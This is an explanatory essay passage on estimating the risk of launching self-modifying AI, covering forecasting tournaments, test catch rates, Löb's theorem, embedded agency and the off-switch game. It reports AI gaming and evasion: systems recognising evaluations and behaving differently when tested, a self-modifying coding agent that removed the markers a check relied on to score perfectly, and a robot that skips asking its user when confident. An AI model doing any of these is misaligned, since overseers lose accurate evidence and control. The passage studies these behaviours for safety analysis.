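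A developer who doesn't want to choose a prior could use a confidence level instead. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 299 trials in a row without a failure would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%. So 299 clean trials show a risk below 1% with 95% confidence. This means that the method would pass a system whose risk is 1% or more less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that she should have 95% credence that this particular system's risk is below 1%, because that credence depends on a prior. With the flat prior, she would reach it after 298 clean trials. The optimist would have about 82% credence before any trials.

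Nobody has a record of 299 launches of self-modifying AI. A developer might run 299 trials inside a sealed test environment, but trials that can safely fail probably differ from the launch in the respect that matters most.

### Reference classes and theories

Without a record of launches, a developer can estimate the probability of catastrophe from a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. Her choice of class determines which row of the table applies. If the developer with the flat prior counts her system as another AI release, after 1,000 that didn't end in catastrophe, p is 0.1%. If she counts only AIs that redesign themselves, she has no cases and p is 50%. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which class she should use.

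The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI have no usable reference class. They accept that this is a matter of degree, since every choice of class involves some intuition. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. For car accidents, they suggest, the estimate might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for political events such as a Greek exit from the euro, which the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock said people could treat as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much harder still for extinction from AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution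 and accidents with mass deaths as classes, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Anyone who counts the technologies that have caused human extinction will find none, because nobody would be left to count if one had. This weakens an argument a developer could make, that people have introduced hundreds of new technologies without going extinct.

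A theory can sometimes supply a probability when there is no record of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes announces that his chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can be that precise because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts, and everything else about the man's behaviour is predictable. A more useful example is an asteroid impact large enough to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has seen one, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from the relation between size and frequency how often very large ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests, together with some physics, suggest how large an impact would have to be to have those effects.

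For AI, the closest attempts estimate how much computing power a system as capable as a person would need, usually by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and note that the estimates do not address whether people would lose control of the system. The second gap is more serious for the developer, because she already has the system and p depends on what it will do.

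### Can forecasters show that they are good at this?

If there is neither a record of past cases nor a theory, a forecaster can still offer a judgement and ask people to trust it because her earlier judgements were good. This works well for elections and wars. Narayanan and Kapoor think it fails for extinction, partly because skill at forecasting other events may not carry over. We wouldn't prepare for an alien landing just because somebody with an excellent record on elections predicted, without evidence, that one would happen within a year.

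They also argue that ordinary track records barely reveal errors about rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%. F is the better forecaster, and they ask how many forecasts we would have to score before F had a 95% chance of coming out ahead.

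Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell F and G apart. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, the floor matters only for a fraction ε of the events, and on those F's expected score is better by an amount proportional to ε. F's advantage averaged over all the events is therefore proportional to ε². Chance variation in which events happen obscures this advantage, and its effect on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴. The Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the result, is even less sensitive. Under it, F's average advantage is proportional to ε³, so the number needed grows as 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion.

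These enormous figures depend on F and G forecasting different events. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them and most of the luck would cancel out. A similar calculation then gives roughly a hundred thousand forecasts under the logarithmic score. If every question also had a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a habit of overestimating rare events "simply empirically undetectable". Given enough time, a research institute could detect it by asking about a thousand unlikely events. It still couldn't show that the habit extends to AI, because nobody has a thousand questions that resemble extinction by AI and will be settled in time to help.

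The developer would care a great deal whether her adviser was more like F or G, because an adviser who never reports a probability below 1% will never tell her to launch.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters give high estimates for another reason. Under the logarithmic score, giving a probability of zero to something that then happens incurs an infinite penalty, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind has an incentive to report something near the top of it. They clarify in a footnote that the incentive is to report the mean of her range, whereas the median might be closer to what people think of as her belief. Suppose she thinks that 0.01%, 0.1% and 5% are equally plausible values for the risk. The developer should launch if the risk is the median, 0.1%, but wait if it is the mean, about 1.7%. An expected-utility maximiser needs the mean. Given the forecaster's beliefs,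 that higher number isn't inflated, because the 5% possibility contributes most of the danger.

### The 2022 tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor considered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the most elaborate and best-executed attempt to forecast such risks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants made their own forecasts, then revised them in teams over four stages, and could win prizes for written reasoning that helped others.

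The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters, so for distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more by accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. "Extinction" here includes the population falling below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means that more than 10% of people die within five years.

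| Caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less and a quarter put it at 12% or more, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

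Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument did little to narrow the gap. They remark that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians methodically sifting evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed about questions that would not be answered soon. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was. This reflects worse on the participants than on Bayes' rule, which allows people with different priors to keep disagreeing when the evidence is thin. But it does mean that the 3% and the 0.38% are probably close to what each group believed before the debate.

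The estimates also depend on who gives them. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The form of the question can matter even more, at least for people without training. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million.

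Reciprocal scoring may not pick out the better judges. The superforecasters who scored in the top fifth had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts had 0.24%, both well below the medians for their full groups. But these were only 16 superforecasters and five experts, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known well.

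In the switch-on example, the two groups' median estimates for extinction by 2100 lead to opposite decisions. At 3%, the expected utility of switching on is −2, so the developer should wait. At 0.38%, it is +0.62, so she should switch the AI on.

She shouldn't use either number as the risk of a single launch, because both cover everything anybody does with AI until 2100. If the 3% came from ten equally risky and independent launches, each would carry a risk of about 0.3%, and a developer with the experts' beliefs could judge her own launch acceptable. All ten developers could reason this way and together accept the full 3%. The forecasts also take into account whatever precautions the forecasters expect from governments and companies, and they don't compare the risk if she launches with the risk if she waits. If the chance of extinction were 3% with her launch and 2.5% without it, launching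 would add only half a percentage point.

The forecasts also include the chance that nobody builds such a system. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or something equally transformative. On that assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, which is the developer's threshold, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. These estimates are closer to her situation, but they still cover every such system in the world.

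### Why state a number at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that officials should not base policy on these figures. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they allow that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. But they think governments owe the public a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. They also hold that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. A developer deciding whether to risk everyone's lives is private only in a legal sense, so it isn't obvious that she should be exempt from giving the public such a justification.

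Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in words that are harder to check. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* quotes Tetlock as saying that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, which helps experts who want to avoid being proved wrong. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* cites research in which people put numbers on such words. For "possible", the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. In the switch-on example, a word that vague could mean a probability well above the threshold or well below it.

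Narayanan and Kapoor fairly reply that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimistic. Their remark also shows why numbers are useful, since readers can work out that the two would keep that label for a probability of around 0.015%, which they could not have learned from the word "negligible".

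Numbers also make it easier to find mistakes in somebody's reasoning. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, puts the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the power grid at 1%, and says that such an attack would raise his estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times his total. If he had said only that catastrophe was "very unlikely" and that a big attack would worry him, nobody could have noticed the inconsistency.

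People can also score a probability once the outcome is known. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The changing forecast was more informative than the opinions in this case, but one success doesn't establish much, and wars have far more precedents than self-modifying AI.

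A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a harder objection, questioning how they can be confident that restrictions on AI are likely to increase the risk if the probabilities are too unreliable to support restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible for governments with many policies to choose from, but the developer has to launch or wait, and the estimates people give fall on both sides of 1%.

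### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, which can be tested relatively soon. The 2022 tournament included questions of this kind, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI did much better than both groups expected.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
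|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A Bayesian can compare the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters gave to what actually happened. On the Olympiad, the experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would be strong evidence if the four surprises were independent. The fair figure is far lower, because all four came mostly from language models improving faster than people expected.

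The experts' lead also disappears outside AI. Both groups expected more progress in green technology than there was, and experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Perhaps experts expect more change in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

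Other exercises found similar errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin, and they continued to do so in the second year, after machine-learning researchers had improved. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report, says that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But that was only five problems out of 15, and one reader noted that earlier models had together already solved three of them.

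In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. Superforecasters, previously the more cautious group about timing, now expected 80% reliability on eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030.

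Forecasters don't always guess low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a separate survey, in which the median forecast for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts for several other benchmarks were fairly close, and only the one for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was badly off, by 20 percentage points.

All these results concern how fast AI improves, but an extinction forecast also depends on how likely extinction is once very capable AI exists. The survey that followed the tournament gives an idea of how much each part matters. Without any assumption about when such AI arrives, the experts' median probability of extinction was about nine times the superforecasters'. When both groups assumed that it arrives by 2070, the experts' median was still six times as high. So if benchmark results convinced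 every superforecaster that such AI was coming, most of the disagreement would remain, because it is about what AI would do, and we can learn little about that from a score in mathematics.

The institute also checked directly whether the participants who did best on the resolved questions took a particular view of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The developer therefore can't pick her advisers by their results so far, though this finding comes from only 38 questions, few of them about AI. More questions will resolve in 2030.

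Surviving until 2030 will not help much to show which group is right either. The experts' median probability of avoiding extinction by AI before 2030 is 99.98%, and the superforecasters' is 99.9999%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.0002 to 1. Even surviving until 2100 would favour them by only 1.03 to 1, which would move someone who started out undecided between the two groups from 50% to about 51% in the superforecasters' favour.

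Estimates of the risk itself have not obviously risen as progress has sped up. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance of doing so by 2050. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 0.35% and 5% for the same dates. The panels were different, so the lower estimates may reflect who was asked more than any change in experts' views.

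The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects risk forecasts from AI models. Such forecasts deserve some respect on ordinary questions. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 AI entries rank above the superforecasters on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that nobody yet knows how far this skill declines on less ordinary questions, including conditional ones, where a forecaster must estimate how one event would change the chance of another. When the institute tested AI models on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse. The developer's question is conditional, because she needs to know how much switching on the system would change the chance of catastrophe.

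## What does self-modification do to the evidence?

Forecasts cover AI in general, but the developer can also test the system she has built. When she counted trials without a failure, she assumed that the launch had the same chance of failing as each trial. That is reasonable for identical light bulbs, but a self-modifying AI may change its own design after launch, and her results would then describe an earlier version. A system that was harmless only because it couldn't do much may become far more capable. The AI will also meet situations that no test contained, such as a real chance to copy itself to another company's computers.

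The last of these problems already occurs in ordinary software. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an experiment in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this trick in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant, so a test in such a simulation would have given no warning.

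Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. They conclude that even extensive testing and a gut feeling that the system will keep behaving well aren't enough when the stakes are this high. They also want a formal understanding of what problem the system is meant to solve and why we should expect the system to solve it. A Bayesian needn't accept this demanding standard as a condition for acting, but she does need to know how much a passed test should lower her estimate of the risk.

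### How good does the test have to be?

Suppose 5% of designs like the developer's are dangerous, meaning that they would cause a catastrophe if launched. Her test fails 90% of the dangerous designs and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 designs, 500 are dangerous, and 50 of those pass. The other 9,500 are safe, and 8,550 of those pass. A design that passes therefore has a 50 in 8,600 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.6%, and she should switch it on.

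If the test catches only half of the dangerous designs, 250 of them pass. The risk after a pass is then about 2.8%, so she should wait. Waiting remains the better choice until the test catches about 83% of the dangerous designs.

| Dangerous designs that the test catches | Risk after a pass | Expected utility of switching on |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.06% | +0.94 |
| 90% | 0.6% | +0.42 |
| about 83% | 1% | 0 |
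| 50% | 2.8% | −1.84 |
| 10% | 5% | −4 |

In the last row, safe and dangerous designs fail the test equally often, so a pass leaves her estimate of the risk at 5%.

False alarms matter much less than missed dangers. If the test never failed a safe design and still caught 90% of the dangerous ones, the risk after a pass would be 0.5%. If it failed 30% of the safe ones, the risk would be 0.7%, and switching on would still be the better choice.

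The developer also has to allow for doubt about the catch rate. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the test catches 90% of dangerous designs and a 20% chance that it catches only half. Her average catch rate is 82%, which puts the risk after a pass at just over 1%, so she should wait.

She could try to measure the catch rate by building dangerous designs on purpose and running the test on them in a sealed environment. She would need only a few. If the true catch rate were at the break-even point, the test would have just under a 5% chance of catching 16 out of 16. But that calculation treats the 16 as a random sample of the dangerous designs she might build by accident, when they are a sample of the dangers she could think of.

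### Dangers that appear later

The catch rate is especially doubtful for a self-modifying system, because the test examines the present version, while whether the system is dangerous depends on what happens after launch. The test may catch designs that are already faulty but miss those that behave well now and become dangerous through their own later changes.

Suppose the test catches 90% of the faults that are already present. A design that will become dangerous only later looks just like a safe one, so the test fails it 10% of the time, by accident. If these designs make up a share s of all the dangerous ones, the overall catch rate is

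0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.1 × s = 0.9 − 0.8s

This drops below the break-even point once s exceeds about 9%. So if the developer thinks that one in ten dangerous designs will become dangerous only after modifying itself, she could still have to wait even with an excellent test of the present system.

Repeating the test may not help. If the system passed three independent tests that each catch half of the dangerous designs, the risk would fall from 5% to 0.9%. But if all three tests miss the same half, the risk after three passes is about 3.5%. That is higher than the 2.8% after one pass, because the later tests remove some safe designs and none of the remaining dangerous ones. More testing of the same version also helps little when the main worry is a different version.

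### When a system recognises a test

A system can also pass a test because it behaves differently when it is being tested. To do this, it must be able to distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from standard benchmarks and which from real use.

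Their measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. Both the models and the people were better at recognising tests when the task involved a series of actions than when it was a chat. This is a problem for the developer, because she most needs to test what her system does when it can act.

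The 0.83 is not the probability that a dangerous system would evade her test. Needham and colleagues asked the models to look for signs of testing, which a model might not do unprompted. Recognising a test also doesn't by itself give a system a reason to behave differently. Recognition distorts the evidence only when the system would do something harmful outside the test and has some reason to hide it.

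The catch rate applies to exactly those systems. If a dangerous system sometimes recognises the test and behaves like a safe one, the earlier formula applies again, with s as the share of cases in which it does this. Evading the test only 9% of the time lowers a catch rate of 90% to the break-even point. A developer who can't make her test realistic therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the system's behaviour, such as an understanding of how it chooses its actions.

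### Predicting a more capable agent

Such an understanding has limits. Someone who could predict every move of a chess champion could play as well as the champion by making the same moves. An ordinary player can't predict the moves, but she can be very confident that the champion will beat her. Being unable to predict a more capable agent's actions, while perhaps still being able to predict the result, is called Vingean uncertainty, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

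Soares and Fallenstein apply the idea to an AI that builds or becomes a more capable successor. The first system can't approve its successor by working out what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, it would already be as capable as the successor. It has to reason about the successor more abstractly. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an AI general running a whole war. Engineers might verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement by examining what it can do, but the general's job is to devise strategies the engineers haven't thought of.

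In chess, the ordinary player can predict the result because she knows what the champion is trying to achieve. The developer may not know what her system is trying to achieve. Greater ability makes success more likely if the system's aims are good and catastrophe more likely if they are bad. Evidence that the system has become more capable therefore doesn't raise or lower p until the developer combines it with evidence about the system's aims. She also needs to know whether those aims will stay the same when the system modifies itself.

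### The Löbian obstacle

One way to preserve a system's aims would be to let it make only changes that it can prove are safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. An agent "tiles" if it will approve the construction of agents very like itself, which approve others in turn. They found that the most straightforward design runs into a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

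Suppose agent A acts only if it can prove, in a formal system of logic called T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build agent B, which is faster but follows the same rule. A can't check B's future actions one at a time, so it needs a general argument:

1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves to be safe really is safe.
3. Therefore B's actions will be safe.

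A has to prove the argument's second step within T, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this, even though A already relies on T for its own decisions. According to the theorem, for any claim X, if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T also proves X.

To see why, take a sentence S that amounts to "if T proves S, then X is true". Logicians know how to construct such sentences. Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves that it proves S, and from these it derives X. So if T proves S, then T proves X, and by the starting assumption X is true. All of this reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves "if T proves S, then X is true", which is S. Since T proves S, it also proves X, as shown above.

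Suppose T could prove that everything it proves safe really is safe. It would then prove the statement "if T proves that releasing this virus is safe, then releasing it is safe", and by Löb's theorem it would also prove that releasing the virus is safe. The same argument applies to every other action, so A's standard of proof would allow anything. A logic that is useful as a safeguard therefore can't establish its own reliability in this general way, and so A can't approve B.

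A could approve a successor that used a weaker logic if T could prove that logic reliable. That successor would need a still weaker logic for its own successor, and so on. Each generation could justify less than the one before, even though each change is meant to be an improvement.

None of this shows that B is dangerous. A system that strictly followed the rule would refuse to build B, and the refusal would be safe. The worry is that a developer who wants a self-improving system will have to give it a looser standard, and will then need to know how reliable that standard is.

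The standard may have to be very high. If a system makes 1,000 changes to itself, and each has the same independent chance of corrupting its aims, that chance must be about one in 100,000 or less to keep the total risk below 1%. Ordinary judgement is rarely that reliable. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a system might use something like formal proof for the critical changes and ordinary uncertain reasoning for the rest, much as engineers use formal methods for autopilot software. But this calculation is too pessimistic if the system or its overseers can find and reverse a bad change before it affects later ones.

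### What probability solves

The Löbian obstacle arises for agents that demand proof, so a Bayesian, who is content with a high probability, might think it doesn't affect her. She is partly right, since Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. But Soares and Fallenstein reported the next year that many of the related obstacles carry over to early attempts at combining probability with logic. The two claims are compatible, because escaping one theorem doesn't remove every paradox that comes from reasoning about oneself. Researchers continued to work on the problem, and the LessWrong reading list *tiling agents* includes two attempts from 2018, one of them called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

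*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that later self when it has the chance. The agents follow "updateless" decision theory, which differs from the theory described so far in one respect. An updateless agent responds to each piece of evidence in the way it would have committed to before seeing any evidence.

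They chose this theory because an agent using the usual one can have reason to replace it. In one of their examples, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). After seeing heads, an agent that updates in the usual way refuses, because paying now gains it nothing. If that agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become one that pays.

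Perfect predictors are rare, but similar problems arise when agents that can inspect each other's code make threats and promises. A developer who built a system to follow the standard theory therefore couldn't assume it would keep doing so.

The simplest result of Demski and colleagues concerns an agent that chooses a plan in advance for every observation it might make. They assume that only the agent's outward behaviour affects how well it does. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan then produces the same behaviour without it and is exactly as good, so the agent never has a positive reason to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has settled every choice in advance doesn't need to trust its later self to decide anything.

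They then consider an agent that makes its choices one at a time, without knowing what it will choose later. This is closer to Vingean uncertainty, but it brings back a coordination problem. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, wiping its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, its best choice is also red, and it gets only $5. An agent that could get stuck like this would have good reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to assume that the agent can't get stuck.

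The other assumptions are also strong. Each modification can change only one of the agent's responses and cannot trigger further modifications, which excludes most of what people mean by self-improvement. The agent must also know, or overestimate, how good its later choices will be before it knows what they are. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. They think the restriction on modifications can be loosened considerably, but they have only conjectures about agents with realistic limits on computing power.

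They expect one limit to remain even in better theorems. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences. The developer has the same problem. She can observe a modified system for a month and learn how it behaves during that month, but the 1% threshold applies to everything the change leads to.

Even a perfect theorem of this kind would show only that the system would not choose to change the way it decides. Its aims would then last, which is reassuring only if they are good. The theorem could reduce the share of designs that turn dangerous only later, which would make her tests of the present version more informative, but she would still need the tests.

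### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the common source of the difficulties with self-knowledge by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, affects it only through the controller and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy is playing real life. She is part of the world she is trying to understand, and is much smaller than it.

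Emmy can't hold a complete model of her world, because the model would have to include Emmy, and therefore itself, in full detail. Any decision she bases on the model also changes what it has to describe. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road while its builders look at the map and take a different route to prove it wrong, so no amount of care will make the map accurate. A developer whose system can read her predictions and test plans could be in a similar position.

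This matters for Bayes' rule because standard Bayesian learning starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world and rules them out as evidence comes in. If the true description is missing, updating can go wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose a coin is fair, but somebody considers only the possibilities that it lands heads one third or two thirds of the time. As she watches more tosses, her credence will swing between the two hypotheses forever, and at times she will be almost certain of one. An embedded agent can't solve this problem by thinking harder, because it can't store the full list.

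A Bayesian still has some guarantees. Demski and Garrabrant point out that her predictions will never be much worse overall than those of the best hypothesis on her list. The size of the possible shortfall depends on how much credence she gave that hypothesis at the start. This guarantee helps someone who predicts the weather every day more than it helps a developer who has to get one prediction right, because the whole shortfall might come at the launch.

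Another problem is that no real agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. According to standard probability theory, anyone who knows exactly how the machine is built knows which chute the ball will fall into. But a real person might have the full plans and still be unsure. Similarly, the developer could read every line of her system's code and have no idea whether it leads to a catastrophe. Her uncertainty would be about the consequences of facts she already has, and Bayes' rule doesn't describe how to reduce that uncertainty by thinking.

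An approach called logical induction handles some of this. An agent would have to know every consequence of its beliefs to rule out every possible Dutch book against it, so logical induction only requires it to avoid the sure losses that somebody could find fairly easily. Demski and colleagues start from this approach, but report that it doesn't yet support a satisfactory version of their decision theory.

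Self-knowledge causes problems even for the expected-utility formula. An agent that is certain it will take a $10 note gives probability zero to taking the $5 note beside it. Calculating the value of taking the $5 by conditioning on that choice then requires dividing by zero. Some agents that reason by proof take the $5, because Löb's theorem lets them find a valid but circular proof that taking the $10 would get them nothing. People manage to choose between banknotes without having solved this problem. Demski and Garrabrant object that nobody has a theory of why the successful methods work, though they don't claim that practical AI systems will fail at such choices. The developer would like a theory before she relies on those methods in a system that can rewrite them.

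### Do supervised steps change the decision?

In practice, self-modification looks modest. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a coding system built on its Gemini models, had found improvements that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. People chose the problem and decided whether to use the result.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that is closer to the theoretical case. It repeatedly rewrote its own program, though not the language model underneath it. The name refers to an older proposal for a machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested each new version instead of requiring a proof. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, rose from 20% to 50%.

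They also tried to use the method to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' check relied on. The agent ran in a sealed environment, and the researchers could trace every change. They found the trick, so supervision worked, but this is a small example of a modification that damages the evidence about the modified system.

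Supervision of this kind replaces one big decision with many small ones. Whether that is safer depends partly on how carefully people check each change. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, one in 10,000 would be catastrophic, and reviewers catch 90% of those. The chance that at least one catastrophic change gets through is about 1%, which is the developer's threshold. If reviewers catch only half, the chance is nearly 5%. As AI systems do more of the research, the number of changes will probably grow faster than the number of people available to check them.

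Judging each step separately can also mislead the developer. Suppose reaching the finished system takes 20 steps, each with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. If she credits every step with the full benefit of +1, each has an expected utility of +0.5 and she approves them all. Together they carry a risk of about 9.5%. If the +1 is the benefit of the whole project, each step contributes only 0.05, and she should accept a risk of no more than about 0.05% per step. Calculating expected utility for the whole plan avoids this error, but a company that asks a different committee to approve each step could easily make it.

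The best argument for small steps is that the developer can learn from each one. If the early steps go wrong in some harmless way, she abandons the later ones, so the total risk is lower than the sum of the steps' individual risks. This works only if she is still able to stop and the results of one step are evidence about the next. A change that greatly increases the system's abilities makes that evidence weaker.

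One proposal is to give the system a reason to leave that option open. In the "off-switch game", a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person decide. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the case for deferring with a robot that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The robot thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If it asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the average value is then 30, so asking has an expected value of 18.

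This is an instance of the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent's decision. Neth points out that the theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating can take an impractical amount of computing power, and a sensible agent that knows it is a physical object will allow for the chance that its updating goes wrong. For such an agent, maximising expected utility sometimes means turning down free information. Agents with Buchak's aversion to risk also sometimes turn it down, as the developer did with her free safety test.

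Neth's other objection is that the robot may misunderstand Alice's answer. Suppose the robot is fairly confident, and thinks the value of the booking lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If the robot has even a 1.3% chance of mistaking "yes" for "no" or "no" for "yes", asking is worth slightly less than 40, and it books the hotel without consulting Alice. So a system has the least incentive to defer when it is very confident about what people want, even if it is wrong.

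The developer can't treat the ability to stop as a fixed feature of her plan, because a modification might change it. As long as she can restore the previous version, she loses some time on a bad step but learns from it, and the long record of earlier steps is useful evidence. At the first step she can't reverse, she faces the original decision again, and she may not know which step that is until she has taken it.

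## What if the list of possibilities is incomplete or the model is wrong?

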